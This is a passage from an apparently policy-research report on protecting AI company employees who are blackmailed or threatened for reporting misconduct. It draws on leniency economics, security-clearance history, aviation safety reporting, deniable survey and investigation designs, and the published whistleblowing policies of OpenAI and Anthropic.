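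*Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) applies the idea to a single bribe. An entrepreneur wants to pay an official for an illegal favour. Once the official has her money, he has no reason to do the favour, and she can hardly sue him. She knows this, so she doesn't pay. But suppose they keep proof of the deal, the fine is 100 and the authorities have a 10% chance of finding the proof (these numbers are again invented). Staying quiet then costs her 10 on average. Without leniency, reporting the official would cost her the full 100, so he can ignore her threats. If a confession cuts her fine to 5, reporting him costs her less than staying quiet, so he takes the threat seriously and does the favour.

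The authorities can avoid this in two ways. They can keep the fine for a confessor above the expected fine for staying quiet, which is 10 here, so that neither side can credibly threaten to report. Or they can offer a reward so large that at least one side would report even after the deal had gone through. Moderate leniency creates the danger, and Buccirossi and Spagnolo point out that it is also the usual policy, perhaps because people dislike paying wrongdoers. Their result concerns one-off deals, so leniency may still help to break up long-running criminal relationships, which depend on trust.

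The same thing could happen inside an AI company. Suppose the person threatening Ruth were a colleague who had helped her leak the document. He couldn't normally report her without incriminating himself, but immunity for anyone who confesses would remove that obstacle and make his threat believable. The company could deal with this by denying immunity to anyone who has used the threat of a report to get something, which is similar to Felli and Hortala-Vallve's fix.

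Laboratory experiments suggest that the danger is real. In *Symmetric vs. asymmetric punishment regimes for collusive bribery*, Engel, Goerg and Yu (2016) ran the same bribery game in Bonn and Shanghai. When bribers and officials faced equal punishment, bribers were less likely to report and officials were less likely to grant the favour. Punishing bribers more mildly than officials therefore seems to have helped bribers get what they had paid for. In a cartel experiment, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, leniency deterred more cartels from forming but stabilised those that survived. Rewards for whistleblowers brought prices down to the competitive level.

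Even so, research on cartels mostly supports leniency. Harrington (2012) reviews the theory and concludes that leniency programmes make collusion harder overall, though numerical work that Harrington co-wrote found that partial leniency can make it easier than no leniency. In another experiment, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) found that leniency deterred people mainly through the fear that a partner would report them. A coercer might well fear that his target will report him if they work at the same company, but he has less reason to if he uses a false name.

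Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a 1997 Chinese reform that widened the gap between the punishments for giving and taking some bribes. Corruption prosecutions fell sharply afterwards. In the paper's model, leniency for both the giver and the taker can weaken the incentive to report, which would explain the fall. The paper also suggests that the reform may have reflected greater tolerance of small bribes. Fewer prosecutions could in principle also mean fewer bribes.

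Leniency that covers only part of what a confessor has done can also leave a coercer with something to threaten. A FREE Policy Brief on cartels that also bribe officials gives the example of a firm that has to disclose bribery, for which it has no immunity, when it confesses to price-fixing. Fear of prosecution for the bribery can keep the firm loyal to the cartel. Spagnolo (2016) recommends a single office where wrongdoers could report several crimes and receive leniency for all of them.

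Ruth faces the same gap if only her employer has promised to forgive the leaked document. If half of the 100 she stands to lose at work would come from a prosecution, the company's promise would cover only the other half, and her loss from reporting would be 70 instead of 34. That is still less than the 88.8 she loses by complying, but she would need to be much surer that the company would keep its word.

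## Confession without dismissal: the record of security clearances

A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information, and the officials who grant clearances have worried about blackmail for decades. The US government first tried to keep out people with a secret that someone might use against them. Later it stopped punishing people for one such secret, being gay. It now requires clearance holders to report blackmail themselves, which is roughly what Ruth's company would want her to do.

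### Excluding people with secrets

In 1953 an executive order made "sexual perversion" a ground for removing federal employees, and agencies used it to dismiss gay staff as security risks. *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991), a study for the Defense Department, mentions more than 600 removals on this charge in 16 months. Some were at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, which probably had few secrets to protect. The government lifted its general ban on employing gay people in 1975, but its guidance on clearances stayed vague or restrictive until the early 1990s, according to *Security Clearances* (GAO, 1995), a review by Congress's audit office.

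One of the main arguments for excluding gay employees was that a foreign agent could threaten to expose them. The policy might have worked if vetting had identified every gay applicant, but it mostly caught people who were open or unlucky. Those who hid their sexuality well kept their jobs, and a coercer could now threaten to get them dismissed, so the policy created much of the leverage it was supposed to prevent.

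Officials sometimes still treated blackmail as a risk when there was no secret left to expose. Benning Wentworth, who worked for a defence contractor, held a clearance when officials heard in 1966 that he might have had a relationship with a particular man two years earlier. He denied that relationship but announced publicly that he was gay, and his representative told the hearing that Wentworth was proud of it. The hearing examiner still found him open to coercion, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Gayer v. Schlesinger* (Fahy, 1973).

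The examiner relied on Wentworth's denial of the one relationship and on the belief that gay people as a class gave in to blackmail. An appeals board added that wide publicity would only make him a more obvious target. This confuses the risk of being approached with the risk of giving in. Publicity might have helped a foreign agent find Wentworth, but it left the agent with little to threaten him with.

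The relationship Wentworth denied is a better argument, because he evidently still wanted to hide it. But the department had given him a reason to hide it, since he could have lost his clearance by admitting it. The board also pointed out that he could face prosecution, because the examiner had found that every state except Illinois treated his conduct as a crime. Changing the clearance rules could not have removed that threat.

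The court set aside the revocation because the department had asked Wentworth far more about his sex life than its authority allowed. It did not reject the coercion theory, and it left officials free to start again, but they would have to consider how widely known his private life was. The director of the clearance programme could not remember anyone known to be in gay relationships receiving a clearance.

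### What Sarbin and the auditors found

Sarbin studied the 117 Americans then in the Defense Department's espionage database, an earlier version of the one Herbig used. Researchers had identified six of them as gay. Five had volunteered to spy, and a heterosexual friend had recruited the sixth. Their main motive was usually money, followed by resentment, much as for the other spies.

Sarbin concluded that none of the six had been blackmailed, but one of them, Raymond DeChamplain, claimed that Soviet agents had blackmailed him. DeChamplain was an Air Force sergeant with heavy debts who received $3,800 from the KGB. His colleagues knew he was gay but had not told his commanding officer, so blackmail was at least possible.

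This seems to conflict with Herbig's view that threatening to expose someone as gay used to be one of the two usual means of coercion. If such blackmail had been common, one would expect more than one doubtful case among the six. But Sarbin's short biographies came mostly from newspapers, and a spy who had been blackmailed over a secret might have kept it even after his arrest. The six cases also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knew how many clearance holders were gay.

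Soviet intelligence seems to have targeted gay staff. Sarbin reports that one Soviet handler asked a US Marine which embassy staff might be vulnerable, and counted gay staff among them. In another case, foreign agents threatened to expose a woman as a lesbian unless she spied for them. She refused and reported them, which meant revealing her secret. A reporting channel is supposed to encourage this behaviour, but the case is a single anecdote from an official.

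Sarbin argued more broadly that the danger comes from the consequences of disclosure, such as disgrace, prosecution or the loss of a job. The argument therefore applies equally to adultery, bankruptcy or an undetected crime. "Having a personal secret is what makes one vulnerable," he said in 1989, in the Los Angeles Times article *Challenge to Military's Anti-Gay Stance Found in Report Dismissed by Pentagon*. The Pentagon had just rejected an earlier report he co-wrote, saying it went beyond what officials had asked for.

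GAO checked whether people were still losing clearances for being gay. In fiscal year 1993, eight agencies denied, revoked or suspended 2,526 clearances. The auditors examined 129 of these decisions and found none based on sexual orientation. They also asked for cases through more than 30 gay and lesbian publications and contacted lawyers and campaign groups. This produced 25 complaints, nine of them from 1991 or later, and none of those nine people had lost a clearance.

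Eight of the 16 earlier complaints did involve a revocation. GAO attributed these to concealment rather than sexual orientation itself, although the reasons it lists also include health, criminal behaviour and relationships with foreigners. The auditors chose the 129 decisions by judgement, not at random, and left out the CIA, so they could have missed some cases. On espionage, GAO mostly repeated Sarbin's six cases.

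GAO also found that the Defense Department's written procedures still allowed it to refuse a clearance to anyone who hid their sexual orientation from relatives or colleagues. Yet investigators were not supposed to ask about orientation without a reason, and employees did not have to volunteer it. In effect, the department tried to remove the threat of blackmail by pressing gay employees to disclose their orientation themselves. It was already planning to drop the rule.

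### How good a test the change of policy is

An executive order in 1995 stated that the government would not discriminate by sexual orientation when granting clearances. Known cases of coercion became very rare, but the change was not a controlled experiment, so removing the penalty may not explain the decline.

However, the fall in Herbig's figures came among people who began spying in the 1980s, before the clearance rules eased around 1991. The 1975 decision on ordinary federal jobs would not have reassured someone whose work required a clearance. Any of several other changes could have weakened the threat. Besides those that Herbig describes, about half the states had no law against gay sex by the time Sarbin wrote.

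Allowing gay staff to hold clearances openly is a better test of the old policy. If they had been an unusual blackmail risk, some should have been coerced into spying after the change, but Herbig's count did not rise after 1990.

The lesson for an AI company is also limited. The government came to accept that being gay was not misconduct, so gay employees no longer had anything to confess. Ruth's company can't decide that leaking planning documents is fine, so it has to keep the rule and forgive the person who broke it, which is harder to do credibly.

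### The present rules

Two directives from 2017 govern clearances today. One, the Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information*, requires clearance holders to report any attempt to blackmail or coerce them into giving up classified or legally protected information. They must describe who approached them, how, and what the person wanted. Those who fail to report may lose their clearance.

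Read literally, this leaves out a blackmailer who wants only money. DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry*, an official summary for contractors, lists attempted blackmail without mentioning what the blackmailer wants. Employees could reasonably be confused about what they have to report.

The other directive, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), tells officials how to judge what they learn. Conduct that leaves someone open to pressure is a concern, and so is hiding it. Such conduct includes anything that would damage the person's standing at home, at work or in the community if it came out. The guidelines do not treat sexual orientation alone as a concern.

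The guidelines also give credit to people who deal with the problem. Officials should consider whether a clearance holder reported the matter voluntarily, corrected any concealment before being confronted, and took steps to become less vulnerable. They may also excuse a crime that the person was pressured into committing, provided that the pressure has ended. None of this guarantees a favourable decision, and officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Because this leniency is discretionary, it offers weaker protection than immunity for self-disclosure. Judges were still applying the guidelines in 2026, when *ISCR Case No. 24-01209* (Driskill, 2026) went against an applicant on sexual behaviour and personal conduct, among other grounds.

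### An engineer who paid

*ISCR Case No. 23-02154* (Borgstrom, 2024) concerns the security clearance of a married network engineer at a defence contractor. In mid-2017, around the time he received his clearance, he met a woman on an adult website and wired $200 to arrange a meeting. A man then telephoned, threatened to tell the engineer's wife and demanded more money.

The engineer paid about $3,000 to $4,000 and stopped only after his bank suspended his account. He admitted that he might otherwise have continued. In a separate case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which decides disputes over contractors' clearances, the victim paid $3,000 and the blackmailer then asked for another $5,000. Both cases fit Leppamaki's account of why one payment leads to another.

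The engineer told neither the police nor his company's security officer. He was embarrassed, and he said he had not known he was supposed to report it. When an investigator asked about the transfers in April 2023, he admitted what had happened and promised to tell his employer, but he did not tell his employer until after his hearing in September 2024. By then he could no longer claim credit for coming forward before anyone confronted him.

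Borgstrom accepted that the engineer was unlikely to do the same thing again, and the engineer's supervisors praised his work. But his wife still didn't know. He was certain she would leave him if she found out, and he said he wouldn't tell her even if the blackmailer came back. Borgstrom refused the clearance because the engineer was still open to coercion. The reasoning is harsh but coherent, because his employer's forgiveness could not have removed the threat to his marriage.

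An early report might have helped him but would not necessarily have saved his clearance. Dorsey (2022), in *ISCR Case No. 20-03120*, considered a man who had exposed himself on a video call that a stranger recorded. The man paid $1,000 over two days, refused to pay more and told his security officer the following month. His employer documented the incident and took no action against him, and his family knew about it.

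Dorsey still denied him a clearance, partly because of his contacts with foreign women. On the blackmail, Dorsey said there was no evidence that the man had stopped making such calls with strangers. The man had asked for a decision based on the written record and did not respond to the government's file, so he may have missed a chance to supply that evidence.

The Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals reached a similar result in *PSH-21-0006* (2021). A contractor's employee reported that two people were extorting him, after he had paid them thousands of dollars. The department suspended his clearance, and a judge declined to restore it, partly because he had not reported the extortion promptly.

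These decisions don't show how often people who report lose their clearances. Judges hear only cases in which officials object, so someone who reports early and keeps her clearance never appears in a published decision. Unfortunately, a frightened clearance holder who looks up what happens to people who confess will find these same decisions.

### Do people come forward?

The main objection to relying on self-reporting is that people pay blackmailers anyway because they fear for their careers. Sean Bigley, a former clearance investigator and lawyer, makes this point on the careers site ClearanceJobs. His office saw a couple of clients a year who were facing blackmail or worried about it. He warns that people who confess can lose their clearance because of the underlying conduct, and may give up their right to silence in a criminal case. He also complains that most security briefings barely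 mention blackmail.

Even so, Bigley thinks someone facing an active threat should usually go to the police at once. Someone who does has at least an argument for keeping the clearance, while someone who gives in has almost none. But this is a reason to report the threat only if the person expects officials to find out anyway. Someone who thinks a single payment will end the matter may prefer to pay and risk discovery.

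In another ClearanceJobs article, Bigley discusses secrets such as affairs, children whose paternity is hidden from a partner, and undetected crimes. He points out that a crime can be too old to prosecute and still count as a blackmail risk. A promise not to prosecute would not be enough for someone with such a secret, because they could still lose their clearance.

Military investigators describe the same fear among victims of sextortion, which is blackmail using sexual images. The U.S. Army's *Army CID warns of internet sextortion scams* reports more than 450 known victims across the services, who lost over $560,000 in total, or roughly $1,200 each. The criminals often threatened to send the images to commanders, and many victims paid to protect their careers. Military Times' *Sextortion*, published earlier, put the number of reports to Air Force investigators since 2012 at about 70.

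These figures don't show what share of victims come forward, because they leave out victims who stayed silent. Investigators may also have found some of the known victims by tracing the criminals. An anonymous survey would give a better estimate. In the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Sextortion targeting DAF's youngest members, AFOSI warns*, an official says that embarrassment keeps some airmen from going to law enforcement and that a discreet or anonymous route makes reporting easier. This is plausible, but it is an investigator's impression and not a measured result.

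### A firmer promise in aviation

US aviation regulators come much closer to offering immunity for self-disclosure. Pilots and others who break a flying rule can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could fine them and suspend their licences, so NASA took over.

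If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence for it, even if it learns about the violation some other way. It can still record that she broke the rule. The promise has several exclusions:

- deliberate violations
- crimes and accidents
- violations that show the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

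NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, but it passes on reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people in aviation largely trust the arrangement. The number is weaker evidence that the promise brings out serious secrets, because filing takes little effort and a pilot can send a report as insurance whenever she thinks she may have made a mistake. Flying has become safer for many other reasons, and it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

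A pilot can check in advance whether the promised protection covers her, but a clearance holder has to confess first and then wait for an official to weigh everything known about her.

### What an AI company could promise

Ruth would not qualify under the aviation rules, because she emailed the planning document on purpose. If a company copied those rules, its promise would cover only honest mistakes and would miss many of the people a coercer has talked into breaking a rule.

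The company would have to promise, in writing and in advance, that someone who reports a threat keeps her job, pay and shares despite the smaller breaches that led to the threat. It would need to give examples of what counts as small. The promise should also cover demands for money, since a blackmailer who starts by demanding money can ask for files later.

Even if the company doesn't dismiss Ruth, it would be right to take her off the servers that hold the weights while it investigates. For many clearance holders, losing access means losing the job. An AI company can avoid this by moving her to other work on the same pay, though a small company may find that difficult. Unless the company promises to do so, she could reasonably see losing access as being dismissed.

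Aviation's ten-day limit looks too strict for blackmail. The man in Dorsey's case would probably have missed it, even though he reported fairly quickly by the standards of these decisions. It would be better to reduce protection gradually over time and keep some of it for people who have already made a payment. The company should not require Ruth to tell her family, because that requirement would repeat the Defense Department's old mistake. It would have to accept that a coercer might still have some private leverage over her, and limit her access accordingly.

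A company could not sensibly forgive everything. If Ruth had knowingly handed over the weights, lied in her report or kept helping the analyst afterwards, promising to keep her on would endanger everyone else. The company also can't prevent prosecutors from charging her, or give up the claims of users whose data she has exposed. It would probably need to limit full forgiveness to one occasion, as aviation roughly does, so that staff don't become careless about strangers who offer them money.

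Wherever the company draws the line, a patient coercer will try to get Ruth to cross it before he makes his first threat. The company could therefore offer more limited protection to people who have committed a serious breach. It might dismiss them but agree not to sue, and tell prosecutors that they came forward. An employee who had already copied the weights would then have some reason to report the copying before the coercer passed the weights on.

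## Hiding the reporter from the person who made the threat

Owen, the safety tester whose manager has threatened to dismiss and sue him, has nothing to confess, so a promise of leniency doesn't help him. He needs to report the omitted test without his manager finding out that he did. An anonymous hotline may not hide him. Suppose only three people saw the model fail that test, and Owen has already told his manager that he plans to go to the regulator. If he uses the hotline and a regulator asks the company about the test a week later, the manager will have only three suspects and a reason to suspect Owen first.

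### A threat that costs nothing to make

The manager can work this out without seeing the report, because he can see the investigation that follows it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this situation with a wrongdoer, a witness and an investigator. The investigator commits to one probability of investigating after a report and another of investigating without one. The wrongdoer, who knows both probabilities, decides whether to misbehave and tells the witness how severely he will punish her if there is an investigation. She then decides whether to report him.

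If investigations only follow reports, each one shows the wrongdoer that the witness talked. He can threaten her with severe retaliation, and if she keeps quiet, no investigation takes place and he never has to carry out the threat. He therefore avoids the harm that retaliating might do him, since he could lose a good employee or face a lawsuit. Having more witnesses doesn't help, because he can threaten all of them.

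Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose investigating some of the time even when nobody has reported anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Owen's manager threatens him with 100 units of harm if there is an investigation, and that Owen cares enough about the test to accept up to 70 units of harm for reporting it. The table compares a regulator who investigates after every report and never otherwise with one who investigates 75% of the time after a report and 25% of the time without one.

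| | Probabilities of 1 and 0 | Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if Owen reports | 100 | 75 |
| Expected harm if he keeps quiet | 0 | 25 |
| Extra harm from reporting | 100 | 50 |
| Threat needed to silence him | over 70 | over 140 |
| Average harm the manager must then inflict on a silent Owen | 0 | over 35 |

The second policy halves the extra retaliation that reporting brings, so Owen reports. The manager could raise his threat above 140 to keep Owen silent. But a quarter of the time, an investigation would still take place even though Owen had said nothing. The manager couldn't tell whether Owen had talked, so he would have to punish him anyway to keep the threat working.

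How much doubt this creates depends on what the manager believed beforehand. If he thought there was a 10% chance that Owen would report, an investigation raises it only to 25%, but if he thought the chance was 50%, it rises to 75%. Owen would have been much safer if he had never told his manager what he was planning.

The scheme also depends on the manager having something to lose by retaliating. He risks very little by giving a bad performance review, so he could give one to all three testers after any investigation. This is a reason to combine deniability with a ban on retaliation that has working remedies, which give him more to lose if he punishes people who kept quiet.

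Fairly few random investigations may be enough. In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's numerical examples, retaliating would also do the wrongdoer great harm, and the best policy is to investigate after half of all reports and in about 5% of other cases. Ignoring half the reports lets the investigator keep the probabilities of investigation with and without a report close together while troubling fewer innocent people. A government that did this might look as if it were protecting wrongdoers, so Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that it could investigate every report. Keeping the three-to-one ratio in Owen's example would then mean investigating a third of the cases without a report.

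The randomness can also be built into the reporting form. The witness privately picks one of two lotteries, with either a 75% or a 25% chance of triggering an investigation, and the system stores only the result. Someone who broke into the database, or a manager with a friend in the compliance department, would find no record of who had complained.

### What an absence of reports proves

A company whose hotline receives no complaints may have no misconduct, or it may have frightened everyone who knows of misconduct into silence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that for any fixed probabilities of intervening with and without a complaint, both strictly between 0 and 1, any number of complaints is compatible with any share of people doing wrong, from none to all.

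Comparing two policies is more informative if the ratio between the probability of an investigation after a complaint and the probability without one stays the same. Their rule is to give witnesses enough deniability that they start to complain, and then to investigate more often at a constant ratio, for example by raising the probabilities from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. Witnesses then have the same reasons to speak or keep quiet as before, so a change in complaints must come from a change in managers' behaviour. If complaints fall from 12% of teams to 5%, at least 7% of managers have stopped misbehaving.

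This doesn't work if the ratio also changes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel construct a case in which complaints fall from 70% to 30% while wrongdoing rises from zero to 30%, because some of the original complaints were malicious.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also offer an anecdote from Britain. Until about 2004, the regulator that checked listed companies' accounts investigated only after complaints. It then began to examine a number of companies every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. The companies' own auditors were best placed to complain, and they could now blame a routine check if a client came under investigation. The rise fits the model, but a more active regulator also becomes better known, which could increase complaints too, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel say there are other explanations.

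### Experiments with altered answers

Researchers have tested deniability more carefully in surveys. The oldest technique, randomised response, dates from 1965. The respondent secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a one or two regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on anything else, so a "yes" doesn't prove much. But a frightened person can ignore the die and say "no", and if everyone else does that, a "yes" is incriminating again. Hard garbling removes that choice by having the survey system change some "no" answers to "yes".

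*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) compared hard garbling and randomised response with direct questions in a laboratory game about reporting under fear of retaliation. The experiment ran in Lausanne in 2015, with 720 students across 36 sessions, who earned about 37 Swiss francs each. Hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions. Randomised response did better than expected, since in theory it should have been no improvement. False accusations slightly but persistently distorted the estimates.

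In further sessions, players could learn from other people's experience, and their behaviour moved closer to what the theory predicts. Chassang and Zehnder had already concluded in a 2019 version that organisations can't rely on randomised response in the long run. That seems right for a company that asks the same staff every year. However, *Eliciting private information with noise* (2019), another laboratory study, also found that randomised response made people more truthful. A student with a few francs at stake has less reason than Owen to ignore the die.

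In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested hard garbling on people with more to lose. Outside working hours, they telephoned 2,245 workers from two factories of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer and asked whether a supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They randomly assigned roughly half the workers to garbling and told this group the system would record at least one in five answers as "yes", whatever people said.

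| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. The researchers could estimate these totals without knowing who had actually answered "yes", because they knew what share of answers the system forced to "yes". If it records 20% of answers as "yes" regardless of the response, and 26% of all recorded answers are "yes", then (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 7.5%, of respondents actually answered "yes".

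"Threatening behaviour" included coercion, where supervisors said they would harm workers who didn't meet their demands. Reports of it rose by only 45% in relative terms, probably because workers were already more willing to report it than the other two types.

Confusion about garbling does not seem to explain the increase in reports. About 9% of the garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but when Boudreau and colleagues counted all of these people's answers as "no", garbling still raised each kind of report by more than 3.5 points. The script may also have reassured people by telling them the system was safe, which is harder to rule out. The researchers asked everyone a fourth sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstruct requests for leave. Both groups answered it similarly, which suggests that the garbling group had not just become more trusting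 in general.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, report finding the effect again in a separate community survey and a pilot. They also describe a larger planned experiment with 5,377 workers, which gives everyone similar reassurances and compares direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%. If workers respond to the garbling rate itself, the higher rate should produce more reports. The researchers also plan to ask about fatal accidents, and can check the answers against newspapers to see whether garbling leads people to report things that never happened.

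In the first experiment, nobody investigated the supervisors, and senior managers received only totals. The experiment therefore shows that deniability makes people more willing to report, which is an important part of the theory, but not that deniability protects them once somebody acts on their reports.

A similar survey could help fill the gap in evidence on how often AI company staff are coerced. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees have received threats, and all 10 would say so. If the system picks exactly 200 people in advance and records a "yes" for each of them whatever they answer, the estimate will typically be off by fewer than two people. If each person has a separate 20% chance of being picked, the typical error is about 16 people, which would make the survey useless.

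In small groups, fixing the number of forced "yes" answers in advance can reveal that someone complained. If the system forces exactly one "yes" in a team of five and a leak shows two, at least one person really complained.

### Innocent people and malicious reports

Random investigations fall partly on innocent people, which is unfair and can make honesty less attractive. In another of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, a manager gains 5 from misconduct and loses 10 from an investigation if he is guilty, or 4.5 if he is innocent. Suppose an investigation follows 70% of reports, and the witness reports him whenever he misbehaves. Misconduct then leaves him 2 worse off on average. If the regulator investigates 20% of the time without a report, he loses only 0.9 on average by being honest. If the regulator raises that to 50%, he loses 2.25, and misconduct becomes the better choice. Random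 checks on AI companies should therefore put little burden on innocent people, for example by collecting test records automatically.

Deniability also protects a worker who falsely reports an honest manager, and it could make threats of false reports more believable. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of false reporting by checking whether garbling had a larger effect on workers with enough schooling to become supervisors, who might gain if a supervisor were removed. They found no consistent pattern, but no supervisor was going to lose his job over the survey, so the workers had little to gain by lying. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses to noisy reports, such as training or a closer review of the manager. This seems sensible, although it would do little about a falsified safety test.

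Sarnoff and Sayed (2025) show in *Misconduct in Organizations* that making reporting easier can sometimes leave employees worse off, because managers switch to harmful acts that employees won't bother to report. Owen's manager, for example, might stop threatening to dismiss him and instead quietly keep him off every interesting project.

### Practical forms in a small team

An AI company or its regulator could hide reports among routine contacts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among six ways countries could check whether others are keeping to an agreement on AI. They consider both methods relatively simple, with precedents elsewhere, but are unsure how well either would work. Interviews depend on how well the people involved can lie, and whistleblower programmes depend on how many people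 are involved and how loyal they are.

If the regulator interviews every tester each quarter, Owen's manager learns nothing from knowing that she has spoken to him. The manager might learn something from the length of the interview, if Owen takes two hours and his colleagues take ten minutes. A stricter version would send every employee to an outside verifier's office for an hour each, with nobody from the company present, whether or not they had anything to say. The verifier would also have to wait until everyone had visited before acting, or the company could suspect whoever had visited most recently.

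None of this hides what Owen said. If the regulator then asks about the omitted test, the manager can again narrow the source to three people. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) argues more generally that whoever receives a secret report needs independent grounds for any action they take on it. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proposes random audits that put a measurable limit on how much an observer can learn about any single report by watching which audits take place.

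For a small team, the random checks have to cover what the witness knows about. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so a regulator could probably inspect a quarter of them each year. But if a company runs 500 safety tests and the inspector picks a few at random, she would hardly ever pick the omitted one, and asking for it specifically would still expose Owen. It would be safer to request the raw results of every test at every inspection.

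Encrypted tip systems protect a message on its way to a journalist or regulator, and can hide the sender's identity from whoever receives it. They can't remove clues from the message itself, such as a detail that only three people knew. Using one may also raise suspicion. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) compares whistleblowing with an older puzzle in computer security, in which two prisoners must plan an escape without leaving any evidence that they are communicating. In a small team, the software on Owen's work laptop or a record that he opened the test file late one evening could be enough to make him a suspect.

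A reporting escrow is a third party that holds a report and releases it only when a second report about the same person arrives. No one has to accuse that person alone, and two people who tell the same story are harder to dismiss as troublemakers. But the second report may never come. In the Bangladeshi teams where at least one worker reported harassment, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that there was a second victim only 8% to 17% of the time, depending on the type of harassment. They conclude that a rule requiring several victims would miss most cases. However, they had suitable answers from only about seven people per team, and teams averaged 53 people, so many of these victims probably had harassed colleagues whom the survey didn't reach.

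Seven is a realistic size for a team at an AI company, so the low figures may be a better guide there than in the factory. With three testers, releasing a pair of reports also exposes two of the three. Escrow suits Ruth even less, because the analyst blackmailing her probably uses a different name with each target. The reports might not match, and hers could still be unreleased when his deadline passes on Friday. An escrow should at least let people mark a report as urgent and release it immediately.

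The analyst is outside the company and can't see an internal investigation, but he can ask Ruth why she hasn't sent the weights. If the company suspends access only for people who report threats, and he knows this, he can infer from her suspension that she reported him. If it also suspends people at random, or enforces the compulsory holidays that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, Ruth can truthfully say she is locked out this week, and he has less reason to carry out his threat at once. In a team of two or three server engineers, the company would have to lock each one out fairly often to make this believable, and somebody else would have to keep the servers running.

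## Reporting channels at AI companies

OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, a few months after a public row over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. A California law, SB 53, now requires large AI developers to run an internal channel through which staff can report concerns anonymously.

### What the companies have published

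OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, distinguishes reports of misconduct from reports of AI safety concerns (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, for example through fraud, harassment or mishandling data. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers or society, even if nobody has broken a rule.

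The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin non-profit that supports staff at AI companies, calls Anthropic's whistleblowing policy partial. According to the initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own commitments on managing the risks of more capable models. Anthropic says that separate, unpublished policies deal with other misconduct.

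| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives reports | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance, Security, or a hotline called the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
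| Anonymous reports | Yes, and the company can reply | Yes, through an outside firm's software |
| Who investigates | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal for misconduct; Compliance reviews safety concerns with experts | AIWI's summary names no separate investigator |
| What the company promises | No retaliation, and normally an update within 30 days | No retaliation, and reviews of whether the company follows the policy |
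| Results published | No | No regular reports |

Anthropic has described more of its wider system to the Future of Life Institute, including protection for people who report outside the company (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). xAI kept its policy private, explaining in July 2025 that the policy applied only to xAI employees (the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01*, 2025). This is an odd reason for secrecy, since most companies' policies mainly cover their own staff, and it suggests that contractors may have no protection.

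According to AIWI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also not published a full policy by January 2026. AIWI doesn't rate Microsoft, but it has studied the cases of six named whistleblowers, including Shane Jones, who worked there. Jones raised concerns about violent and sexualised pictures from Microsoft's image generator, and the company later updated some safety features. All six whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside. Because these cases all became public, they can't show how often an internal report is enough.

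OpenAI's coverage of contractors is wide, but the company asks them to report to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI staff or is an emergency. If a stranger blackmails a contractor, she might reasonably conclude that she should tell her staffing agency. The agency probably can't cut off her access to OpenAI's servers, and it may find it easier to dismiss her than to help.

### Ruth under OpenAI's policy

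OpenAI's policy does not mention blackmail or coercion. If Ruth's company had adopted it word for word, she would be asked to report misconduct by colleagues and by third parties the company works with, such as suppliers, but the analyst is neither. The only part of her story that the policy would clearly cover is her own email, which she wants to hide. It fits two of the listed examples, mishandling restricted data and disclosing confidential information to outsiders.

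She could still report the threat, because OpenAI welcomes reports of things it hasn't listed and tells people who are unsure to come forward anyway. But she would have to choose whom to tell, and the policy lists the security investigators among several options without telling threatened employees to go to them. They are probably the best choice, since they can get her access suspended and may have seen the analyst's methods before. If she tells HR instead, she depends on HR to pass the report on quickly.

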